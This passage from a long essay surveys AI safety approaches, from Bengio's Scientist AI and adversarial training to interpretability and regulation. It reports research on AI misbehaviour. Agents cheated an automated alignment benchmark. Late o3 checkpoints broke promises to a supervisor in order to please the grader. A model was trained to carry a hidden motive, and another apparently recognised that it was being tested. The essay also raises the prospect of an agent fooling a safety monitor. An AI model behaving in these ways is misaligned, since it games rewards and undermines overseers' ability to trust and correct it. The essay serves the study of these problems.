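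The omission of adversarial queries matters because LawZero plans to use the system first to watch agents such as Claude and Gemini and block dangerous actions, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an opinion piece from November 2026. A malicious user, or the agent itself, could search for a description of a harmful action that the predictor rates as harmless. This would be the same kind of attack as the one on the Alps photograph, and Bengio and colleagues leave defences against it to future work. They have also specified what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but have not yet supplied a complete algorithm for it.

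Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and no settled view of what its eventual product would be. Two months later LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin. Be Giant expects the first working products in 2027. The funding should pay for experiments that could show whether C is small, but none of this is evidence that the design works.

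Bengio also does not offer the design as a substitute for restraint. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. The Be Giant article claims only that regulation alone cannot solve a technical problem.

### Safety by design in China

Chinese researchers outside Zhang's group have also called for building safety in from the start. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. Its co-authors include Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two prominent computer scientists at Peking University. The risks they identify are models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine with an uncontrollable consciousness of its own. "Security" in the title therefore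 has the broad sense of *anquan*, which also covers safety. Liu and colleagues propose to assess a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. They would also make models interpretable, strictly limit the models' basic values and standardise the technology.

The article by Liu and colleagues is much closer to Western worries about loss of control than Zhang's mountain and beer bottle are, but it is vaguer than his designs. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises it for using "consciousness" to mean both a desirable ability to learn and dangerous evasion of control. Liu and colleagues propose instilling human values through evolutionary algorithms, but say that recreating the human value system this way is extremely difficult. Despite the article's title, they also call for non-technical countermeasures, including international cooperation and the training of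 specialists.

He Jifeng, a computer scientist known for his work on the mathematical theory of programming, takes a position closer to the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Global Times reports that at a forum in Shanghai he called for formal methods and alignment techniques to build safety into how AI understands knowledge and reduces risk, and said that AI must never become an opaque black box. Verification does not itself require transparency, since the proof about the tank would hold for a controller that nobody could read, as long as its behaviour matched the rule. He also wants explainability and traceability, which would help people find out what went wrong when an assumption failed.

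Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has the best slogan, which is to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI". He also proposes a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance together along a diagonal line on a graph. The angle of that line depends on the units of the two axes, and there is no agreed unit of safety. The laboratory does back the slogan with one of China's largest and best safety research programmes, including much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

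The laboratory's main attempt to make safe AI is a model called SafeWork-R1. It was fine-tuned on worked chains of reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that can be verified. According to the essay on Chinese scientists, this doesn't obviously differ from how other leading developers train their models. The method includes no symbolic layer, no proof and no ban on learning from consequences. If SafeWork-R1 turns out to be safer than its competitors, that will support training deep learning models better rather than replacing them.

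## The case for making deep learning safe without a successor

SafeWork-R1 is an ordinary deep learning model with more careful training, and many AI researchers see no need for a different kind of system. They can point out that simpler methods running on faster computers have outperformed most attempts to improve AI by building in human knowledge. If that continues, a third generation that depends on written knowledge could be out of date by the time it arrives.

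### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gives the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes a pattern that has recurred over 70 years. Researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first and is personally satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, search and learning on a massive scale.

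Computation keeps getting cheaper, which helps search but not hand-written rules, such as a chess program's rule about pawns. If the price of computation halved every two years, a search that costs $1 million today would cost about $31,000 in ten years.

Sutton gives four main examples. In chess, researchers who had studied the structure of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a DARPA-sponsored speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. In vision, researchers discarded hand-designed detectors for edges and other features once networks could learn their own.

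The chess example is less clear-cut than it seems, since Deep Blue also drew on masters' games. More importantly, all four examples are about performance, and none shows that a network with more computation is harder to fool or easier to control. The lesson bears on security indirectly, because if a knowledge-based system is safer but much less capable, most people will probably use something else.

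Rogers (2026), in slides for a machine-learning conference, distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and the soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. The examples support only the soft reading. Sutton also accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, though he thinks they tend to in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other. On this view, a hybrid is possible but unlikely to succeed.

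Sutton himself doubts that language models follow his lesson. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that they use enormous computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge from the text of the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they gained a great deal from scale but will eventually run short of human text. His view is a problem for anyone who quotes the essay to defend today's chatbots. It doesn't support Zhang either, because Sutton's complaint is that language models depend too much on human knowledge.

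### Reasoning without hand-written symbols

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, concede more to the critics. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet they write that deep learning has fundamental deficiencies that scaling alone cannot overcome. Networks need far more examples than people do, adapt less well to changed conditions, and do best at perception and other tasks people find effortless. Deliberate, step-by-step reasoning was still at an early stage.

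They differ from Zhang and Marcus in their remedy. They want networks to do what symbolic AI was meant to do, including reasoning in steps, recombining pieces of knowledge and handling variables, but to do it all with vectors, which a network can learn from data.

The advantage of vectors is that similar things get similar treatment. To a symbolic program, TUESDAY and THURSDAY are simply two different tokens, and a rule about one has no bearing on the other unless somebody writes a further rule. Suppose a network has learned the vectors (0.9, 0.1) for Tuesday and (0.8, 0.2) for Thursday. A unit that subtracts the second number from the first gives 0.8 and 0.6, so if it fires above 0.5 it fires for both. Whatever the network learns about Tuesdays through that unit also applies to Thursdays. (This is a nuisance if the shop in question closes on Thursdays, and the network then needs examples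 that separate the two.)

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton put some of their hope for reasoning in attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each part of the network compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of other parts, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those parts contain. This lets a translation network pick out the source words relevant to the next word. Attention can also select an item by its position and pass it on whatever its value, which is close to the operation on variables that Marcus found missing from simpler networks. Researchers had already trained transformers to solve integrals and differential equations symbolically.

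The three also expect networks that recognise an object from the geometric relations between its parts to be far less vulnerable to attacks, because attacks exploit the difference between the information people use and the information networks use. This is almost exactly Zhang's diagnosis, without the symbols. Their proposal was a prediction rather than a result, and the arithmetic of the three detectors for legs, head and tail applies to it too.

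Two of the three have since looked beyond language models. Bengio is developing Scientist AI, and The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) mentions that LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory pursuing other methods. Their article defends learning in neural networks, a broader subject than chatbots.

### Training on the attacker's inputs

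The most direct repair for adversarial examples is to put them into the training. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty on the examples as they come. Adversarial training minimises the average penalty after an attacker has done the worst to each example:

f* = argmin E[max l(f(x + δ), y)]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input x, and the maximum covers every change within a fixed limit, such as 0.05 per pixel. The noise that made the model label the Alps as a dog hardly affected the old average, but the new average uses the worst case for each picture.

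The toy classifier with 100 inputs gave a picture of a mountain a score of +0.3, and an attacker could lower that score by 0.5. Suppose a second classifier uses only ten of the inputs, with weights of the same size, and gives the picture +0.2. The attacker can lower its score by only 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05, which leaves +0.15, so the answer is still right. Ordinary training would favour the first classifier because it does slightly better on the clean picture. Adversarial training would favour the second because it withstands the attack, and nobody would have to define a mountain to get this result.

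In practice nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it by running an attack. A ten-round attack adds ten passes through the network for each batch of examples. The protection also covers only the kind of change the engineers allowed for, so a network that withstands faint noise may still fail when an object has a sticker on it.

Chatbots are harder to protect this way. Developers train them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but text has no equivalent of limiting changes to an image to 0.05 per pixel. An attacker can reword a request, add a string of nonsense or make it part of a story, and no one can list every possible variation.

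### Post-training and automated repair

A language model fresh from its first training continues text in whatever manner the text suggests. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. In the version based on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

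If three quarters of people prefer A to B, the formula gives A a score about 1.1 higher than B's. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the scores are least reliable for answers unlike any that people compared. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. Developers can instead write down a set of principles once and have a model compare answers against them. In both cases, training optimises a score used in place of someone's judgement.

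Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well such repairs work when AI does the research. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including hallucination, obeying instructions hidden in data, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, deception and power-seeking. This is a much wider range than Zhang's doctored pictures. The models to be repaired were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

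For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The rules forbade using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 counted as 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark.

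For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as fair, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

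About three quarters of the agents' methods built training data partly from the small model's own outputs. This is good evidence that no successor is needed, at least for these faults, because the network could already produce the better behaviour and training made it more common. But the repairs were partial. In comparison runs on caving in to users, the complete system achieved between 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

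In a larger trial that was closer to current practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers did not test whether such gains last through a long further round of reinforcement learning.

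Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. A benchmark makes such cheating detectable, and the ten failures were suitable for automation because people already knew how to measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not safe.

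### Pleasing the grader

A less visible problem is that a model might learn to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the model's work. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. In the same way, a classifier that detects wolves and one that detects snow will give the same answers if all the wolves, and no other animals, are photographed in snow.

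The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader. They started with checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behavior it had read about.

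Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when two of those three conflicted with each other instead, so the late checkpoint had not just become more suggestible in general.

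The experiment used one training run, the tests were mostly short, and the checkpoints had none of the safety training that a developer would add before release. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce the problem, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in the models people use. The documents don't explain the 87% either, because the late checkpoint broke its promise about that often before reading any. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour.

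Rewarding honesty may not keep a model honest when no grader is present or when the grader is easy to fool. Developers usually correct a false shortcut by adding examples that expose it, such as huskies in snow. But here the grader also scores the new examples, so a model that predicts the grader well will do well on them too, and training won't correct the shortcut.

### Looking inside the network

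If two models behave identically, researchers can only look for a difference inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to do this. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person could name, and for circuits, which are the steps by which features combine to produce an answer. Single units are often a poor guide because the same unit can respond to unrelated things, as the supposed bird detector did. A stronger test is to alter a feature and check whether the output changes as predicted.

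Some of this work tries to make networks readable from the start, for instance by training them to use few weights or few features at a time. The Tsinghua group's six-layer network with mostly inactive units took a similar approach, which suggests that the two camps differ less in their experiments than in their stated positions.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing text, into ordinary sentences. One network writes an explanation of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the explanation alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and the reconstruction.

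The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor using the method identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data responsible. Without the method, the figure was under 3%, even with other interpretability methods. This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive at least 85% of the time.

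In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the method's explanations also indicated 16% of the time that the model had identified the situation as a test. Its written output never mentioned this, and behavioural tests had missed it. In ordinary use the figure was below 1%. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes invent details that are not in the text. An invented quotation is easy to check, but a false account of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. The scoring does not fully solve this, because it rewards explanations that allow a good reconstruction, and two networks could in principle learn wording that carries the right information without describing it truthfully. Unlike MYCIN's printout, these explanations come from one unreadable network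 translating another. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript or to monitor a model throughout its training.

Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current interpretability methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss. For now, these methods look more useful for finding possible problems to investigate than for certifying that a model is safe.

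### Whether the cause remains

Someone who accepts Zhang's diagnosis can object that these methods leave the cause in place. Adversarial training changes which inputs fool a network, post-training changes which answers it gives, and interpretability may reveal a fault without removing it. The network still fits a function to examples or rewards. Zhang's group made a similar point about image classifiers in 2020, noting how quickly new attacks had broken most defences.

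The o3 experiment is the best recent support for this objection. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training a reward-seeking model against bad behaviour may only teach it what graders reward in particular settings. But the cause in that case is the pursuit of reward, which written knowledge would not obviously remove. Zhang himself proposes using reinforcement learning to teach machines concepts such as eating and sleeping, and a hybrid trained that way could also learn to do whatever its grader rewards. Bengio's Scientist AI addresses this cause more directly than the other alternatives to ordinary deep learning, because it never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

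Defenders of deep learning can reply that no rival approach yet works on systems as capable as today's deep learning models. Scientist AI is still in development, and the strongest proofs of safety cover software components such as seL4. Sutton's alternative is an agent that keeps learning from experience after its release, but according to The Tech, he told an MIT audience in May 2026 that he could not show large-scale examples because the necessary learning methods were not ready. Claude Opus 4.8 is capable enough to do safety research, and anyone who wants to make it safer this year has to work with its existing neural network.

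This is a strong reason to keep improving the repairs, though it does not show that they will be enough. The lack of a working rival is also partly a result of funding. DARPA's main programme on joining networks to symbols cost about $47 million over four years, less than a twentieth of what LeCun's laboratory alone has raised. Critics could have said much the same about neural networks with hidden layers in 1969.

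## The case for relying on rules and institutions

Symbolic hybrids, proofs about controllers and better-trained networks are all technical remedies. Many people who study technology and public policy doubt that these can ever be enough, and Zhang Bo, who has himself called for legal constraints, would agree with some of what they say. How much harm an AI system does depends partly on who uses it, for what purpose, and who has to pay when it goes wrong. Societies settle those matters through law, liability and public bodies, and the argument for relying on them is much older than deep learning.

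### Weinberg's technological fix

A technological fix is a technical device meant to solve a problem that would otherwise need a change in behaviour or institutions. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) credits Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with coining the term in 1965.

Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently. A good device requires far fewer decisions. For example, a woman on the contraceptive pill has to remember it 365 times a year, while an intra-uterine device requires one decision. Weinberg also cited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's observation that safer cars would probably cut traffic deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully.

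Some of Weinberg's other fixes have aged badly. He thought the hydrogen bomb might be the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, and he expected huge nuclear plants to be desalting seawater on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, which did not happen on anything like that scale. But he acknowledged that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that putting one into effect takes social action. The safer car is an example of the need for social action, since Congress had passed a law three months earlier letting the government set car safety standards.

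Although Weinberg named the technological fix and was enthusiastic enough about it to recommend the hydrogen bomb, he concluded that "technology will never replace social engineering." He thought technology could give reformers more options and more time, but he rejected the strong claim that it can do without rules.

### Vaccines, reading and doctored pictures

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson published an article in *Nature* on when such fixes succeed. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three rules:

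- The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three criteria. They work even in a badly run health system, because the vaccine itself provides most of the protection. Teaching children to read meets none of the criteria very well. No method has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century.

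Resistance to adversarial examples looks more like vaccination. Faint noise can make a network label a picture of a mountain as a dog because of how the network computes its answer. A network whose answer stayed the same under every change of up to 0.05 per pixel would not have this weakness, no matter who owned it or how carelessly they used it. Success also has a reasonably clear measure, the share of pictures the network still gets right under attack, although a weak attack will make any defence look good. Adversarial training provides a technical core of sorts, a standard method that engineers can repeat and improve. It is far less effective than a vaccine, but researchers at least know what they are trying to improve.

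Deepfake fraud depends on people and institutions as well as on AI. For example, a clerk might get a video call from someone with the finance director's face and voice, who orders an urgent transfer. The fraud succeeds only if a generator produces the fake, the clerk believes it, the company lets one clerk send a large sum, and the bank pays. A generator built not to imitate real people stops only those criminals who can't find another one. A detector might help, but it can only show that the video is synthetic, and companies also use synthetic presenters for honest purposes.

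Everyone agrees that less stolen money is better, but it is hard to tell whether a fall in thefts came from the detector, staff training, the bank's new procedures or a police raid. There is also no stable core to improve, because a forger can train the next generator against the current detector.

The doctored picture and the video-call fraud both involve an opponent who adapts, but they differ mainly in where the remedy lies. With the picture, the fault and the remedy are in the same network, whereas the closest thing to a remedy for the fraud is outside the AI. If staff may not pay a new account until they have called the director back on a known number, even a perfect fake on the video call will fail. That precaution slows every honest payment, and a company that has never lost money this way may not bother with it, so banks or legislators might have to require it.

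The three rules are only a rough test. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, gives the counterexample of Alessandro Volta, who invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard core to improve. A technical cure for deepfake fraud is therefore possible. But when a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to expect success only in the long term, with a significant chance of failure, so there is little basis for telling the clerk's employer to wait for a cure.

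### The email that might be a fraud

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. A good one mentions an urgent deadline on a real project and asks the reader to click. The model that writes the email never receives the harmful part, which is the page behind the link, and an honest project manager might ask it for exactly the same words.

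Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for such an email and ten of them are fraudsters. If all the requests read the same, the model cannot refuse fraudsters more often than anyone else. To refuse nine of the ten, it would have to refuse nine tenths of all requests, including those of 891 honest people. More training would not help, because the input does not contain the information that separates the two groups. A mail scanner at the recipient's end, however, can inspect the link.

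This is a stronger point than the familiar one that jailbreaks are easy, because a model that never broke its rules would still write the email. Disinformation poses a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase reluctance to get vaccinated. A propagandist could have a strictly truthful model summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context by hand.

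Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also want the companies that host models to look for misuse after the fact, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose one account in 100 belongs to a fraudster, and a certain kind of query is three times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest user. After one such query, the odds of fraud are 3 to 99, or about 3%. After ten, if each counts as independent evidence, they are 3¹⁰ to 99:

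59,049 / (59,049 + 99) ≈ 0.998

Real queries are not independent, so suspicion should grow more slowly than this. But a long history of queries is still much more informative than a single query.

Nobody monitors a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, and a company that does monitor its users has little reason to publish what it finds. Narayanan and Kapoor would require everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They admit that nobody has a good account of how to divide liability between the developer and the person who misuses the model.

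At a forum in Beijing in 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua computer scientist (not to be confused with Zhang Bo), proposed labelling digital humans the way advertisements are labelled and registering every robot to a person or company that would answer for it. Registration should help when a legitimate company's machine causes harm, but a fraudulent caller who imitates a finance director is unlikely to register.

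### Faults that do belong to the model

The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is broader than its argument, which is mostly about misuse. They make exceptions for output that is harmful no matter who asks for it, such as sexual images of children, and say their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and adversarial inputs.

Those concessions are necessary because some faults are in the model itself. The network that labelled the Alps as a dog would make the same mistake in a photo album or in a car, though only in the car could it kill someone. The late checkpoint of o3 is a clearer example. Its tendency to please the grader was in its weights, so it would have been present in any product that used the model, and an email scanner would not have corrected it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and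 others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't really disagree, since they say that aligning models is worthwhile but insufficient.

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as writing text, weaken the argument from missing context. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the relevant context, and a developer could reasonably train it to refuse. A careful criminal could divide the job among several agents so that none had the full context, but that takes some skill, and much of the concern is about people without any. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, a UN-appointed scientific panel warned in July 2026 that advanced AI may let novices commit fraud.

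The argument from context therefore holds for much misuse but fails for many errors and for loss of control. The case for relying on institutions to address those hazards needs a different argument.

### Why a developer might skip a test

Even where a technical remedy exists, somebody has to pay for it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) make this a central part of their case for regulation. The group includes Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua, and many of the best-known AI researchers in North America and Britain. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They warned that without binding rules, companies may cut corners to gain an edge and leave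 society to deal with the consequences.

A simple model of two rival developers shows how competition could do this. Each must decide whether to spend three months on a safety test before releasing a product. The figures are invented and give one developer's profit.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 3 |
| Developer skips the test | 14 | 8 |

Skipping the test pays better whatever the rival does, earning 14 rather than 10 if the rival tests and 8 rather than 3 if it doesn't. So both skip it and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. Neither has to be reckless or stupid for this to happen. A fine of 6 for skipping the test reduces the bottom row to 8 and 2, so testing then pays better in both columns. If the regulator catches only one offender in three, the fine has to be 18 to have the same effect.

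A company may underinvest in safety even without rivals, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $5 billion. The test is worth $50 million to society. But a company with assets of $500 million can't lose more than that, so the test is worth only $5 million to its owners, who save money by skipping it. Bengio and colleagues want the law to hold developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This should work well enough for harms that a company can afford to pay for. For larger harms, liability has to be combined with duties that apply before release.

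Customers can also punish a careless company. If enough of them left a developer that skipped the test, the 14 and the 8 in the table would shrink and no fine would be necessary. Concern for reputation probably explains some of what developers spend on safety. But it works only for faults that customers can detect, and it can discourage a company from looking for faults. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that built the best possible hacking system to test its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for hackers.

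### Checking the developer's word

Outsiders need some way to check what a developer says about its model, because they can't rely on the developer to volunteer everything. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a large survey of the science, found that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they can't reliably show that it isn't. Imagine a model that does something dangerous in one situation out of 1,000. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen tests all miss it is

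0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If people then use the model a million times, the dangerous behaviour will occur about 1,000 times. The problem is worse if the developer picks the tests, or if the model behaves differently during testing.

Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require leading developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. The auditors could examine the model's internals and train it further, since a model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed after a little extra training. Few companies would voluntarily give their critics this access.

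Even with that access, auditors will miss things, so the *Science* article would put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument setting out the hazards, the precautions and claims that evidence could prove false. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts to look for holes in the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false. A public body could know less than the company as long as it knew enough to recognise a bad argument. That is still demanding, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

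The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since restated the case with more official weight. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, chiefly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. It adds that by the time the evidence policymakers need is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so this is not an entirely independent opinion. But the panel has 40 members from 37 countries and included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

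According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, dozens of instruments for governing AI are already in use, but they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness", and the institutions that could assess AI independently "remain embryonic". The UN panel quoted in the article means this as a reason to build those institutions. For now, though, the case for relying on institutions largely depends on ones that barely exist, and critics of third-generation AI make much the same complaint about Zhang's machine.

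### Slow laws and shared ignorance

Some of the best objections to relying on regulation come from people who favour it. Xue Lan, who helped write the *Science* article and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, said that every law has to go through several rounds of argument, while AI develops very fast (translated in Geopolitechs, *Xue Lan most LLMs in China are encapsulated*, 2024).

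Xue also said that regulation normally resembles a game of cat and mouse, in which a company knows what it is hiding and the government tries to find it. With AI, companies may not know what worries the government, and the government may not know what risks the technology brings, so sometimes neither side knows about a danger. Inspection powers work well for uncovering secrets, but they are much less useful against dangers that nobody in the company has noticed, which have to be addressed through research.

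Xue also complained that misusing AI is cheap, while preventing misuse costs far more than the harm it might do. Taken literally, this would be a reason to tolerate the harm. He may have meant that defenders have to spend far more than attackers, which is plausible and would also be a problem for purely technical defences.

Xue proposes what he calls agile governance. In *Agile Governance*, an interview with Kuo recorded in 2026, he said that by the time officials finish a thorough process, the thing they set out to regulate has already changed. He argued that they should move fast, accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and stop treating companies as the enemy. This seems sensible for deepfakes, where officials can correct a bad rule the following year, but it is harder to recommend for irreversible harm. A regulator that treats companies as partners also depends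 more on what they choose to share, which is a problem if they can profit from skipping a test.

The *Science* article proposes a different remedy for delay. Legislators would write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically when AI reached specified capabilities and relax if progress slowed. This avoids the years of debate, provided that someone chooses the right capabilities and can measure them.

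Institutions can keep safer machines off the road as well as dangerous ones. Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, recalls Californian officials telling him some years ago that driverless trucks were technically ready for long-distance routes. The trucks might have prevented accidents caused by tired drivers, but the officials did not expect companies to adopt them quickly because drivers' unions were strongly opposed. Xue nevertheless counts liability rules, auditing and certification as part of the infrastructure that AI needs, just as cars needed driving licences and traffic lights.

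### Requiring what nobody can build

Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that resists all jailbreaks. If a law required every chatbot to do so, developers would have to withdraw their chatbots, break the law, or (most likely) train them to pass whatever test the regulator devised. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, argues that gaps in tools and expertise can make regulation fail or even backfire. Badly designed registration or approval schemes might not make products safe, and could burden research and protect large companies from competition. A $5 million approval process would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $10 million.

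Sarewitz and Nelson's rules can also be applied to regulation. A law acts through officials, companies and courts, so it embodies cause and effect much less directly than a vaccine does. Its results are also difficult to judge. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* points out how hard it is to trace whether a regulation changed behaviour and whether that change led to a better outcome. By these standards, regulating AI looks a lot like teaching children to read. The failure of a technical fix for deepfake fraud would therefore not be evidence that a legal one will succeed. However, a law can do some things that no design can, such as compensating victims or making banks use existing precautions.

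The best reply to the objection about impossible requirements is that a government can withhold permission until somebody meets them. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary, until adequate protections exist. They do not know whether technical work can solve the underlying problems in time. If it can't, they write, governments would need "extreme governance measures" to stop competition and overconfidence from producing unsafe systems. They would therefore ask more of governments if engineers made less progress, and governments might have to stop companies from building something extremely profitable and persuade rival countries to do the same.

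## Whether deep learning met its predicted limits

Part of the case for a successor to deep learning was that deep learning was running out of room to improve. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had been finding flaws in it since 2014, and they took these flaws as signs of a bottleneck. But their specific complaints were about what networks could do in 2020. They left open how far better algorithms might take deep learning and expected every improvement to advance AI, so judging the article as a set of predictions is a little unfair. The complaints are still worth checking, because any flaw that has since disappeared did so without the remedy they proposed.

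### Textbook questions

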